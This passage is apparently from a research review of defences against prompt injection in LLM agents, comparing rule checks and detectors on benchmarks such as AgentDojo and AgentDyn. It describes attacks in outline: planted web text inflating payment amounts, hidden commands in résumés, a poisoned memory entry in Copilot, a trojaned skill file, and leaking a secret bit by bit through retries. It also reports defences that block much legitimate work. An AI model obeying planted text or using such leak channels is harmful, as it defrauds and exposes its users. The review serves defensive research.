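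PIGuard's failure rate varied widely with the attacker. It was 0% against a fixed list of attacks, 28% against attacks revised over six rounds, and 71% against the stronger attackers in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The last figure comes from a different setup, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two, but an operator who saw only the 0% result could not have predicted either of the higher rates.

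Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. Some requests state everything, while others name an action and leave the details to a document, as when a user asks an agent to pay a bill. The most open requests leave even the action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". With no defence, static attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on the most open tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the other two kinds. With PIGuard, adaptive attacks still succeeded more often on the most open tasks (54.2%) than on the fully specified ones (17.3%). For Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the rate stayed at or below 11% for every kind of task.

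Four of the six researchers also built ROPE, and two of those four helped build PIGuard and DRIFT, so they have a stake in some of these results. They published poor figures for PIGuard, which is evidence of their honesty, but people who had no part in designing ROPE still need to attack it.

A larger problem is that the attackers in *AutoDojo* could change the wording of a planted text but not its goal. This is a fair test of detectors, which depend on wording. Rule checks ignore wording, so the test will tend to make them look more secure than they are. Someone attacking a rule check would look for a different harmful action that the policy permits. The results therefore support only the conclusion that better wording gains an attacker much less against rule checks than against detectors. They don't measure how much an attacker could gain by choosing better goals.

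### What a convincing test would need

The attackers should know the full defence, including its policy. *APEX* (2026) has a sensible design for comparing several defences. It develops attacks against each defence separately, then measures the original and adapted attacks on the same tasks. If every defence faces the same adapted text, the comparison may show only how well that text happens to work against each one.

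Tests of rule checks need a wider range of attacks than tests of detectors. The protocol Narisetty and colleagues propose includes better-worded injections, as well as attempts to give data a false provenance label, persuade the person who approves actions, and leak information through channels the policy does not cover. It should also let attackers choose their own goals. Someone would then have to decide what counts as harm before the test starts, or the designers could say afterwards that a permitted action was never an attack.

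Tests should run the agent on a strong current model. A weak model can fail to carry out the attacker's instructions because it isn't capable enough, which makes any defence look effective. Reports should also include how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes and how often it asks for approval, because a defence can block every attack by stopping the agent from doing anything.

The system should face attacks from programs and from skilled people, including people who did not design it. Gray Swan's competition is a good example, but it tested models with their filters off and did not compare rule checks. A similar competition against complete agents, each protected by CaMeL, FIDES, Progent or ROPE, would answer many of the questions that remain after existing tests.

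Program code should decide whether an attack succeeded wherever it can check the outcome, as in AgentDojo, and people should check the successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did. Testers should also publish the success rate after one, ten, a hundred and more attempts, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. From a single average, readers can't tell an agent that is slightly weak everywhere from one that always fails at a particular task.

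A defence that blocks every attack in a test may still fail against a better attacker. If attempts were independent, about 600 failed attacks in a row would show with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 0.5% per attempt. But attackers who learn do not make independent attempts, and 600 failures by one team are weak evidence of how a better team would do. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing cannot prove a defence robust, so a good test is one in which the testers try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

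## What harm can pass a rule check that works

If a rule check has no bugs and no tool call can bypass it, an attacker can do harm only through calls that the policy allows or in ways that a check on tool calls does not cover. The literature describes five kinds of residual risk, and each depends on something that the check's guarantee assumes.

| Remaining harm | Example | What the guarantee takes for granted |
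|---|---|---|
| A false value in a permitted call | A web page inflates the amount of a repayment | The policy restricts every argument that matters |
| A false answer | A résumé raises its own score | Harm requires a tool call |
| A leak through permitted actions | An outsider infers a secret from whether a message arrives | Secrets get out only as data |
| A wrong rule or label | A planted instruction returns from memory as trusted guidance | The policy and the labels are correct |
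| A harmful step that suits the task | A bug fix installs a malicious package | Whatever the policy permits is acceptable to the user |

### False values in permitted calls

Xiang and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet he bought at a certain shop. The request names the recipient but not the price, so the agent looks the price up on the web, where planted text can make it pay too much. As they summarise it, CaMeL's payment policy for AgentDojo requires that the recipient come only from the user and be allowed to read the payment details. The policy does not restrict where the amount comes from, so it allows the inflated payment. It also blocks payment of a genuine bill whose account number is in an email.

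FIDES's strict policy would close the gap by requiring every argument to be trusted, but it would also block an honest repayment unless the user supplied the price. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, propose something less drastic. Their system, AuthorityFlow, decides which sources may establish which facts for the task at hand. A shop's price list might be allowed to set the price of a bouquet, while a customer's review might not. AuthorityFlow fixes these permissions before it examines any value the agent proposes. It then traces each value to the facts behind it, and accepts a fact f with evidence E only if

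V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ A(E, f)

equals 1. S is 1 if the evidence supports the fact, and A is 1 if every source of that evidence is allowed to establish it. A review that puts the bouquet at $90 gives S = 1 and A = 0, so the payment does not go through.

The researchers built 144 test cases on AgentDojo, each with a clean version and an attacked version of the same task. The attacks left the intended action alone and changed a value such as the recipient, place or amount. These are some of the results for an agent running on the open model Qwen3.6-27B:

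| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| MELON | 79.2% | 86.8% |
| DRIFT | 39.6% | 86.1% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% |
| CaMeL with its policies | 0.7% | 43.8% |

CaMeL let through one of 144 attacks, but it completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent, and an attack on a payment fails if the agent never reaches the payment step. AuthorityFlow reduces task completion much less, but it relies on a model to interpret the request and the evidence, so it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee CaMeL aims for. Blocking a false value also leaves the user's task unfinished. Under attack, the agent with AuthorityFlow completed 27% of tasks, which rose to 58% when a further step proposed a corrected value and AuthorityFlow checked it.

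Wang and colleagues had found the same weakness in two other defences, Progent and MELON. Their survey introduced AgentPI, a benchmark of tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. Both defences stopped nearly all attempts to make the agent switch to another tool, but they gave no significant protection when the planted text changed an argument, distorted a calculation such as finding the lowest value, or supplied a false fact that sent the agent down the wrong branch of a conditional request. For example, a user might ask the agent to book a hike if tomorrow is dry and cinema tickets if it isn't. A false forecast would lead the agent to make the wrong booking, which the user has also authorised.

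Restricting the form of a value doesn't make it true either. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that hides the untrusted parts of a web page behind labelled placeholders. The agent can ask an isolated model about a hidden part, but the answer has to be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. No planted instructions succeeded in the attack tests. On ten simulated websites, the defended agents completed about as many tasks as undefended ones, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. But the researchers assume that an attacker can control the isolated model's answers, so a fake review could still change the rating the agent uses to choose a product.

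All of these success rates come from test cases that researchers wrote. No published study appears to measure how often attackers alter values in the tool calls of deployed agents.

### False answers

A rule check on tool calls has nothing to block when the attacker only wants to change what the agent tells its user. *The Devil is in the Context* gives the example of an invoice for $500 that makes an agent report a total of $50. The user may then act on the false figure, causing harm outside the system.

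Barach's September 2026 study of résumé screening deals with a case of this kind. Its simulated model scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Barach counts an attack as successful if the model obeys a planted command or if, compared with the same résumé without the planted text, the score rises by more than 10 points or the verdict improves to the most favourable class. This is a sensible measure because a command that changes nothing does the employer no harm.

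In Barach's simulation, all 72 manipulated résumés succeeded against a screener with no defence. Filters that removed hidden text, unusual characters and known phrasings still let 16.7% succeed. Marking off the résumé as data stopped every attack, even without filters. That perfect result and the ordering of the defences both follow from how Barach built the simulation, as explained earlier, but Barach expects the ordering to carry over to real models.

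Barach's argument about hidden text is more robust. A recruiter may open the résumé, so an applicant wants to hide any planted command. But invisible text is suspicious whatever its wording, and a program can look for it directly. Barach's detector missed four documents, all with reworded commands in plain view. An applicant who avoids the detector this way risks having a person read the command.

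Real applicants who hide text in their résumés mostly don't use commands. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 for hidden text (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). More than 90% of these contained only claims, such as lists of skills or invented experience. Some dated from 2019, before screening with language models was common, so those applicants were probably trying to influence keyword searches. In the collection that covers the longest period, the share of résumés flagged for hidden text rose from between 0.6% and 0.8% to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

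In a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated, the general detectors Prompt Guard and PromptArmor caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated ones. Zhang and colleagues' own method looks for text that a program can extract but a person cannot see, then uses a model to judge whether the text was hidden deliberately. It costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. They estimate from manual checks of part of the data that 86% of its alarms are correct. At that rate, about 1,750 of the 2,030 résumés it flagged were manipulated, so their figure of roughly 1% for manipulated résumés is less clearly a lower bound than they suggest.

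This is the best measurement of how common any of the five kinds of harm is. It covers only attempts, because the data did not include hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test live systems. It also leaves out visible false claims, which Barach excludes too, as a problem of truthfulness rather than injection. The result for an employer is the same, and the only remedy is to check the claim with someone other than the applicant.

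### Leaks through permitted actions

An outsider can sometimes learn a secret without receiving it, as in the earlier example of a message that an agent sends only if an email mentions a merger. CaMeL blocks simple cases like this because its interpreter records that the decision to send the message depended on private data.

*The LLMbda Calculus* describes two less obvious gaps. First, CaMeL's labels follow the steps a program takes, but a skipped step can also reveal information. Second, the interpreter runs inside ordinary code that retries after a failure and does not track labels. Whether the check blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about it.

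One such answer rarely matters, but k answers can distinguish 2ᵏ possibilities. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 answers are enough to identify it, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Limiting retries would therefore limit the leak, but the agent would abandon some tasks that another attempt would have completed.

The same paper reports that CaMeL's designers call a formal treatment of their system a "crucial direction" for further work. FIDES deliberately does not block leaks through the agent's choice of steps.

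The LLMbda paper proposes as a remedy a small programming language in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. To treat an untrusted value as trusted, a programmer must write an explicit instruction, which a reviewer can find and question. The security theorem, checked in the proof assistant Lean, covers the interpreter that calls the model, but it does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes.

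The loss in task completion seems moderate in the one reported test. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and CaMeL completed half as many with them on. Two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. But AgentDojo scores attacks by whether the agent carries out a chosen goal, so this test does not measure leaks through permitted actions. No one seems to have measured how often such leaks occur in practice. They would be hard to find in a log because the policy allows every action recorded there.

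### Wrong rules and labels

*SPA* (2026) applies information-flow control to agents that persist across requests. It points out that detailed policies can express conditions that simple labels cannot, but security then depends on someone having written each tool's policy correctly and completely. The payment rule that protected Joe's identity but not the amount was incomplete.

Labels can be wrong from the start if an attacker controls a source that the system trusts. A company might treat all internal email as trusted, which would let through an instruction from a dishonest employee. *The Devil is in the Context* also describes a demonstration with a "skill", a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The demonstrator added hidden instructions to a genuine security skill from a collection curated by OpenAI, and Claude loaded them as part of a resource the user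 had accepted.

Nikolić and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if a website's owner is honest and every element of the page has the right label. They argue that this assumption is reasonable because half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, most of which belong to established organisations. Labelling also takes fairly little work, since 15 to 30 rules per site covered all the untrusted regions of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. If the owner provides no labels, a model can infer them from the page's structure without reading its content. The inferred labels agreed closely with human ones, but one wrong label can expose the agent to an attacker's text.

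A correct label can also be lost when a model paraphrases, combines or rewrites what it reads, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes. Treating everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted would be safer, but it could prevent much of the agent's useful work.

Memory makes a labelling mistake last longer. In one published attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein led the assistant to save a malicious instruction in its memory while still producing the summary the user had asked for. The instruction persisted across conversations and influenced later answers. A source label would have limited what the document could do in the first session, but an assistant can treat a memory as trusted guidance in a later session, after the record of its origin has been lost.

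ROPE prevents this for the values it checks by requiring the condition for writing to a record to be at least as strict as any later rule for reading from it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends the safeguards that databases use, including integrity checks, version history, expiry dates and a way to restore an earlier state. Integrity checks show whether someone has changed an entry, but not whether the entry was harmful when the agent saved it. Expiry dates delete useful memories along with bad ones, and an operator can restore an earlier state only after noticing that something is wrong.

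Researchers can now use benchmarks to measure how well attacks through memory and through trusted sources work against a given agent. No one knows how often these attacks occur outside the laboratory.

### Harmful steps that suit the task

A coding agent fixing a bug may read advice to install a certain package. The package looks relevant, and the policy allows installation because many repairs need it. If an attacker controls the package, installing it can run the attacker's code. Xiang and colleagues note that people make the same mistake when they follow troubleshooting advice from the internet without checking it.

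Here the policy may contain no error that its author could have foreseen. The developer wanted a working program and would have accepted only some packages, but nobody could list those packages before knowing the cause of the bug. A stricter rule could reject every package named in untrusted text. But developers often learn from a bug report or an outside manual which package is missing, so the rule would also block genuine repairs.

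A documented attack through GitHub, the code-hosting site, is easier to stop. A user asked an agent to deal with an issue a stranger had posted on a public project. The agent did so, but it also copied information from the user's private projects into a public proposal. Every step was part of a normal GitHub workflow, yet a confidentiality label could have blocked the last one, which made private data public. With the package, the check has to decide before any private data has moved.

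An organisation can allow only packages from an approved list, but someone has to maintain the list, and it will delay work that needs a new package. A sandbox limits what a malicious package can reach, but doesn't stop the package from becoming part of the finished program. The agent can also ask the developer for approval, but this has the weaknesses of approval prompts already described. Detectors are unlikely to help much, because the injected text can read like ordinary professional advice. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Prompt Guard performed near chance on emails of that kind.

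AgentPI includes a related attack, in which the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file and the attacker adds one of their own. Progent and MELON cut its success rate to nearly zero, but with Progent the agent completed fewer than 30% of the benchmark's tasks even when nobody was attacking it. As with false values, these rates come from staged attacks, and nobody has measured how often agents install malicious packages on a stranger's advice.

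### Whether to keep using a source that contained an injection

Several defences remove a planted instruction from a document and let the agent keep using the rest of it. Xiang and colleagues ask whether the agent should still rely on that document, and answer "Probably not in many settings." They regard the question as unresolved and criticise how little attention it gets in work on resistant models.

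Wang and colleagues instead want future systems to isolate the malicious part of a text and keep the legitimate parts, which few of the defences in their survey can do. Rejecting a whole document throws away information that the user needs. Chong Xiang is an author of both papers, and the two positions are compatible if the decision to keep the rest of a document depends on who wrote it.

One sender usually writes a whole email, so instructions planted in one part are a reason to distrust the rest. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 emailed bills is fraudulent, and that half of the fraudulent bills contain planted instructions but only 1 in 100,000 genuine ones does. Among a million bills, about 500 fraudulent ones and 10 genuine ones would contain instructions, so a bill with instructions would have a 98% chance of being fraudulent. These numbers are invented, but such a bill is probably fraudulent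 as long as genuine senders almost never plant instructions. An agent that finds instructions in a bill should therefore stop using the bill for anything that matters and tell the user why.

On public web pages, however, site operators placed about 80% of the injections in the large count described earlier, often to keep AI systems away from their content. Such an instruction is weak evidence that the prices on the page are false. Many pages also have several authors, and a planted comment is little evidence against the product description above it. If an agent dropped the entire page, any commenter could make it ignore a shop or a news site. Labelling each region of a page, as Nikolić and colleagues do, would let the agent reject all text from the suspect author and keep the owner's.

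The decision also depends on how often the detector raises false alarms. If it flags 1% of harmless documents and the agent discards every flagged document, the user loses one in every hundred harmless sources. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them, because a false alarm would harm an honest applicant. As a similar compromise, an agent could keep the source for background reading but require independent confirmation of any account number, amount or address taken from it. Nobody seems to have tested these options against one another.

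### How to measure what remains

For an operator, the useful quantity is the expected loss. Let aₖ be the number of attempts of kind k in a year, sₖ the share that succeed with all the defences running, and Lₖ the average loss from a success. Then

expected loss = Σₖ aₖ · sₖ · Lₖ

If an agent receives 20 bills a year with altered values, 9% of them succeed, as in the test of AuthorityFlow, and a spending limit keeps each loss to $500, the expected loss is 20 × 0.09 × $500, or $900 a year. The 20 is the least certain number because there is little evidence about how often attackers try these attacks, apart from the résumé study, which counted attempts but not their effects.

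The attack success rate on AgentDojo estimates only s, and mainly for one kind of attack. Nearly all of its attacker goals are actions, and each goal stays the same whatever the user asked for, so the harmful call usually looks quite different from the calls the task needs. Xiang and colleagues point out that a real attacker might instead change a transfer of $100 to $1,000. But *The Devil is in the Context* classes some AgentDojo cases as changing only the content of a call or an answer, so the benchmark gives some evidence on false values. AgentDojo doesn't specify which sources the system trusts, so it cannot show what happens when a label is wrong.

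The same paper shows how much a change of goal can matter. The researchers took 40 AgentDojo cases and had a model rewrite them so that the planted text stayed on the user's topic, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed content without changing which tools the agent used. They ran both sets on GPT-5.6-Luna. None of the original attacks succeeded, even with no defence, so the originals could not distinguish a good defence from a useless one. The rewritten attacks gave these results:

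| Defence | Successful attacks out of 40 | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | not stated |
| MELON | 8 | not stated |
| Small text classifier | 3 | 40% |
| PromptArmor | 3 | 90% |
| CaMeL | 1 | 27.5% |

With so few cases, the difference between one success and three could easily be chance, but the change from none to seven for the undefended agent is less likely to be. Such cases take little effort to write, since 35 of the 40 rewrites were acceptable at the first attempt and the rest within three.

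A test of residual risk could combine this method with Barach's way of scoring. The testers would run each task with and without the planted text and compare the resulting payments, answers and saved memories. Because a model can give different results on the same input, they would repeat the clean runs and count only differences larger than the normal variation. The attacker would choose goals to suit both the task and the policy, including goals that the policy permits. Covering more kinds of attack matters more than adding cases. The nine benchmarks that *The Devil is in the Context* examined contain hundreds of thousands of attacks, but 15 of the 36 possible pairings of less common attack properties appear in none of them.

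Laboratory tests cannot measure the number of attempted attacks, but an operator could estimate how many succeed by checking a random sample of its agents' payments, confirming each account and amount with the supplier. If the operator checked 3,000 payments and found no false values, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 payment in 1,000 was wrong. At $500 per payment, losses could still reach $500 per 1,000 payments. Fraud may be concentrated in payments to new accounts, so it would make sense to check a larger share of those and weight the results accordingly.

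## Whether agents under strict rules remain useful

Stricter rules would prevent some of the harm that can still get past a rule check, but they would also block more legitimate work. How much of that work an operator loses depends largely on how often an agent has to change its plan because of something it reads.

### Where fixed plans and policies break

Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents need to revise both their plans and their policies while they work. In their example of the retired web address, an agent that must follow its original plan can only repeat the failed request. To finish the job, an agent must read the new documentation, which is text from outside, then switch addresses and change how it interprets the reply.

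Debugging can require steps that the agent's plan didn't include and access that its policy didn't allow. Suppose a developer asks an agent to run a program's tests and fix whatever fails. The log might point to a loop that runs once too often or to two processes interfering with each other, and these need very different repairs. Each repair also changes what fails next. Or suppose a service crashes only in live use, and the evidence is in a log that the agent's first policy didn't cover. Nobody can say which other files the agent will need to open or change until it reads that log.

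When an agent using CaMeL fails to pay a bill, its plan is usually correct and the payment policy causes the failure. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill sent from a particular email address. The agent can plan to open the email and then pay, but the account number appears only in the invoice, so the policy blocks the payment. A policy that accepted any account number in an invoice would allow this payment, but it would also allow payments to anyone who sends a fraudulent invoice.

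ROPE's rule for named, authenticated senders partly solves this problem. It would stop a stranger who claims to be the supplier, but not someone who had taken over the supplier's mailbox. If the user says only "pay the bills in my inbox", the agent has no named sender to check and needs a record of earlier payments or the user's approval.

### Why flexibility helps the attacker

The more an agent is allowed to change its plan or policy based on what it reads, the more an attacker can influence both by planting text it will read. Xiang and colleagues call this a "security paradox". For example, a log entry that names a missing package may be genuine or planted, and both reach the agent the same way.

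One possible remedy is to write a plan with branches before the agent reads anything. For example, one branch could have the agent look up the new address if the request fails. Xiang and colleagues accept that this works for a few predictable failures. They doubt that anyone could list every error a debugging session might produce, and point out that an attacker may be able to influence which branch the agent takes.

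*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) takes branching much further, in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every click, which exposes its planner to untrusted content. In this design, a trusted planner writes one complete plan in advance, with a branch for each expected situation. While the plan runs, a separate perception model supplies details such as the position of a button. Planted instructions cannot add a step to the plan, but an attacker can manipulate the perception model's output so that the agent takes the wrong branch, for instance to a malicious website. The paper calls this branch steering and concludes that upfront planning needs additional defences against it.

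The dilemma is less severe for plans than for policies. If the policy stays fixed, an attacker who changes the agent's plan can still cause only the calls that the policy allows. FIDES and ROPE both rely on this, since their agents choose each step as they go while the rules stay the same. Changing the policy gives an attacker more options only if the new policy allows more than the old one. So the disagreement is over how often ordinary work needs permissions that nobody could have granted at the start, and whether a person or a tightly limited judge model should approve them.

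### The cost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues give the most detailed figures, for FIDES with GPT-4o and no attacks. They also ran an ordinary agent with the same policy checks, which shows how much the checks reduce usefulness when nothing hides untrusted data from the planner.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES without checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
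| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |

The researchers emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more of the tasks than an ordinary agent with checks. That comparison is fair for someone who has already decided to enforce the policy, but FIDES completes 34 points fewer than an agent with no defence.

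About 24 of those points are lost before any check runs, because GPT-4o often failed to use the isolated model properly or confused variable names. A better model loses fewer points this way. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES without checks came within 6.3 points of an ordinary agent. Today's models are much stronger than either, so they probably lose less to these mistakes than GPT-4o did.

A stronger model can't recover the other 11 points so easily, because many of those failures occur when the policy works as intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the agent's context untrusted, and the policy then blocks the payment or change of address requested in the file.

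Progent appears to reduce usefulness much less on the same benchmark. Shi and colleagues tested it on agents running several different models, with GPT-4o writing the policies, and report that task completion without attacks stayed the same or fell only slightly. But in those tests the system automatically approved every wider policy. When the researchers froze the first policy for the whole task, the agent completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded. The updates had helped by adding tools the task turned out to need and removing permissions it didn't.

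Measurements of CaMeL's utility vary widely. With the open model Qwen3.6-27B, it completed 43.8% of the AuthorityFlow tasks, compared with 90.3% for an undefended agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* reports 77.0% for CaMeL in a different comparison. The same paper reports that Argus reduced utility by an average of 0.7 points across four models, but Argus missed about a quarter of the attacks, so this small loss isn't evidence that agents remain useful under strict rules.

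CaMeL does worse with small models. *CapLite* (2026) compares several defences on 15 small models and reports task completion under attack per thousand tokens. Those figures imply that CaMeL completed about 27% of tasks and Progent about 41%. CaMeL allowed only 20 successful attacks in 13,935 attempts, whereas the systems whose models write their own rules gained their extra completions by letting more attacks through. CaMeL also used 93,700 tokens per task, more than three times as many as an undefended agent.

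### What AgentDojo leaves out

Only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo need replanning or a policy update. A system that failed all six and completed the rest would lose just 6.2 percentage points, so the benchmark barely measures the problem that Xiang and colleagues describe.

Costa and colleagues used a broader definition, calling a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls would solve it for all possible data. This applies to 5% of tasks in the workspace setting, 10% in travel and around 43% in banking and Slack, or about 20 of the 97 tasks overall. AgentDojo therefore tests some dependence on outside data, but has few tasks where a plan stops working partway through.

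The scoring can also overstate how useful a restrictive agent is. Costa and colleagues tested a planner that never saw untrusted data, and it still completed some tasks that should have been impossible for it. Sometimes it guessed the right value. In other tasks the correct result was to do nothing, so an agent that stopped for lack of information got full marks.

Other benchmarks have the same gap. In their February 2026 review, Wang and colleagues found that the five they examined largely overlook tasks in which the user authorises the agent to rely on what it reads. They also judged that 34 of 41 published defences cannot handle such tasks on their own. On their benchmark, AgentPI, Progent completed under 30% of the tasks with GPT-4o-mini. It finished in 79% of the time an undefended agent took because it refused so much work early.

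### Results on AgentDyn

In *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, every task depends on what the agent discovers. The benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. A task takes 7.1 steps on average, and the agent has about 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

Each task also contains at least one outside instruction that the agent has to follow. A bank may refuse a payment above $500 until the agent enters a code from a new email, or a code repository may reject a change until the agent downloads the latest version. A defence that ignores every instruction in a tool output will fail these tasks.

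The researchers ran 12 models. These are some of the completion rates without attacks:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 0% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.3% | 0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

CaMeL scored zero with all 12 models, mostly because of the test's design. CaMeL doesn't revise its plan, and Li and colleagues chose only tasks that require revising it. The result confirms that CaMeL is unsuitable for such tasks, but doesn't show how common they are in everyday work.

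How the researchers set up CaMeL may also have contributed. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn in their work on AutoDojo because it would need extensive policies written for each setting. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, found that developers also have to document the format of every tool's output. An ordinary agent can work out the format when the output arrives, but CaMeL has to write the code that reads the output beforehand. The paper reasonably treats the documentation as a modest one-time job. A test that skips it would make CaMeL seem less capable than it is.

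Progent performed poorly even though it can update its policy during a task. Li and colleagues found that its policy model struggled to choose the right permissions from a large set of tools, and that the mistakes accumulated until the agent had almost no useful tools left. A small error rate matters more in long tasks. If a policy model chose correctly 90% of the time at each step, with independent errors, it would complete three steps without a mistake 73% of the time, but seven steps only 48% of the time.

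For models that already resist simple attacks, strict rules seem to block an especially large amount of useful work relative to the attacks they prevent. Without a defence, 0.9% of the standard attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Progent reduced this to 0.2%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 71.7% to 16.7%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were weak against recent models, and a hand-written adaptive attack raised the success rate without a defence to 3.0%. A determined attacker would probably do better, so the benefit of the rules could be much larger than this test suggests, though the agent would still complete far fewer tasks.

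Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask scored badly. That makes sense for a test of autonomy, but a system then gets no credit for reaching the right result after asking one sensible question, which is how several rule-based designs are supposed to handle unusual cases.

### Fixed rules with a flexible plan

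ROPE did much better on AgentDyn. Ma and colleagues report that with GPT-4o-mini it completed 36.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent, 18.3% for DRIFT and 6.7% for Progent. Only 0.3% of attacks against it succeeded. ROPE's rules stay fixed during the task, but the set of values they accept can grow as the agent reads more from trusted sources.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that policies must change whenever plans do. Many tasks in AgentDyn apparently need new steps and new values but no new kind of permission. But ROPE's result is small. The gap between 46.7% and 36.7% is six tasks out of 60, and each rate has a margin of error of about 12 points. Three of ROPE's five developers also helped build AgentDyn, so a test on someone else's tasks would be stronger evidence.

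AgentSys keeps the plan flexible in another way, by passing only short, formatted values to the main agent. Wen and colleagues report that, with no attacks present, it completed 64.4% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. They suggest that a shorter context helps the model make decisions, so in long tasks the benefits of isolation may offset its drawbacks. But AgentSys remains useful partly because it checks only a value's format, which is more permissive about an account number than FIDES's strict policy.

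### Agents with a narrow job

An operator whose agent does one predictable job can argue that most of these results don't apply. Xiang and colleagues would largely agree, since they exclude agents with predefined workflows from their claims. If a developer writes the steps in advance, the model doesn't have to plan them, and the policy has to cover only a few tools.

The evidence supports this reply for reading and reporting. In the workspace setting, Costa and colleagues class 95% of the tasks as independent of the data, such as summarising the latest emails and sending the summary to a person the user names. Turning on the checks lowered FIDES's score in that setting by only 4.5 points. The evidence also supports the reply where the available actions can do little harm. On travel tasks, the checks did not lower the ordinary agent's score, because the policy let the agent use many of the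 tools after reading untrusted text as long as it revealed nothing confidential.

The evidence that agents remain useful under strict rules is much weaker for payments. Strict rules could work well for an agent that pays a fixed list of suppliers, because the operator can approve the accounts beforehand, but not for one that has to pay whoever sends a valid invoice. FIDES completed only about half of the banking tasks, even with a policy that didn't check where the account number came from. For debugging, open-ended web work and general personal assistance, the tests don't show that an agent could follow a fixed plan without becoming much less useful.

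Even an agent with a narrow job will sometimes request a web address that no longer works. If its workflow is fixed, it stops, and a developer has to repair the plan. That may be acceptable for a weekly sales report, where a delay does little harm and the failure is obvious. None of these studies measured a single-job agent over months of use, so we don't know how much work these repairs would take.

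### A test to decide between fixed and changeable policies

Researchers could settle much of this by running one agent, with the same model, tools and rule check, under five arrangements:

- The first policy stays fixed for the whole task.
- The policy can become narrower but never wider.
- A person approves each wider policy.
- A judge model approves it from a structured record, without reading the outside text.
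- The system approves every wider policy automatically.

Shi and colleagues compared all of these except the judge model on AgentDojo, but they used static attacks, and few of the tasks needed new permissions partway through. A better test would draw its tasks from records of real work, in the proportions found there, including tasks that need no change. People with no stake in any of the systems would mark in advance which tasks require a new step, value or permission. With 1,000 tasks, the margin of error on a completion rate would be about 3 percentage points.

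The attackers should know the arrangement they face and be free to ask for plausible permissions, such as access to one more log file. The testers would record completed tasks, successful attacks and the time people spent on approvals. The choice then depends on the operator's stakes. Let Δu be the additional share of tasks that a changeable policy completes, V the value of a completed task, a the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, Δs the additional share of those attacks that succeed, and L the average loss from a success. Leaving aside the cost of approvals, the changeable policy is worth having if

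V · Δu > L · a · Δs

Suppose an agent with looser rules completes 20 percentage points more tasks than one with strict rules, and each completed task is worth $5. Suppose also that attacks on it succeed 5 percentage points more often, and each successful attack costs $500. The looser rules gain an average of $1 per task and lose an average of $25 per attempted attack, so they are worthwhile only if fewer than 4% of tasks involve an attack. If a spending limit caps each loss at $50, that threshold rises to 40%.
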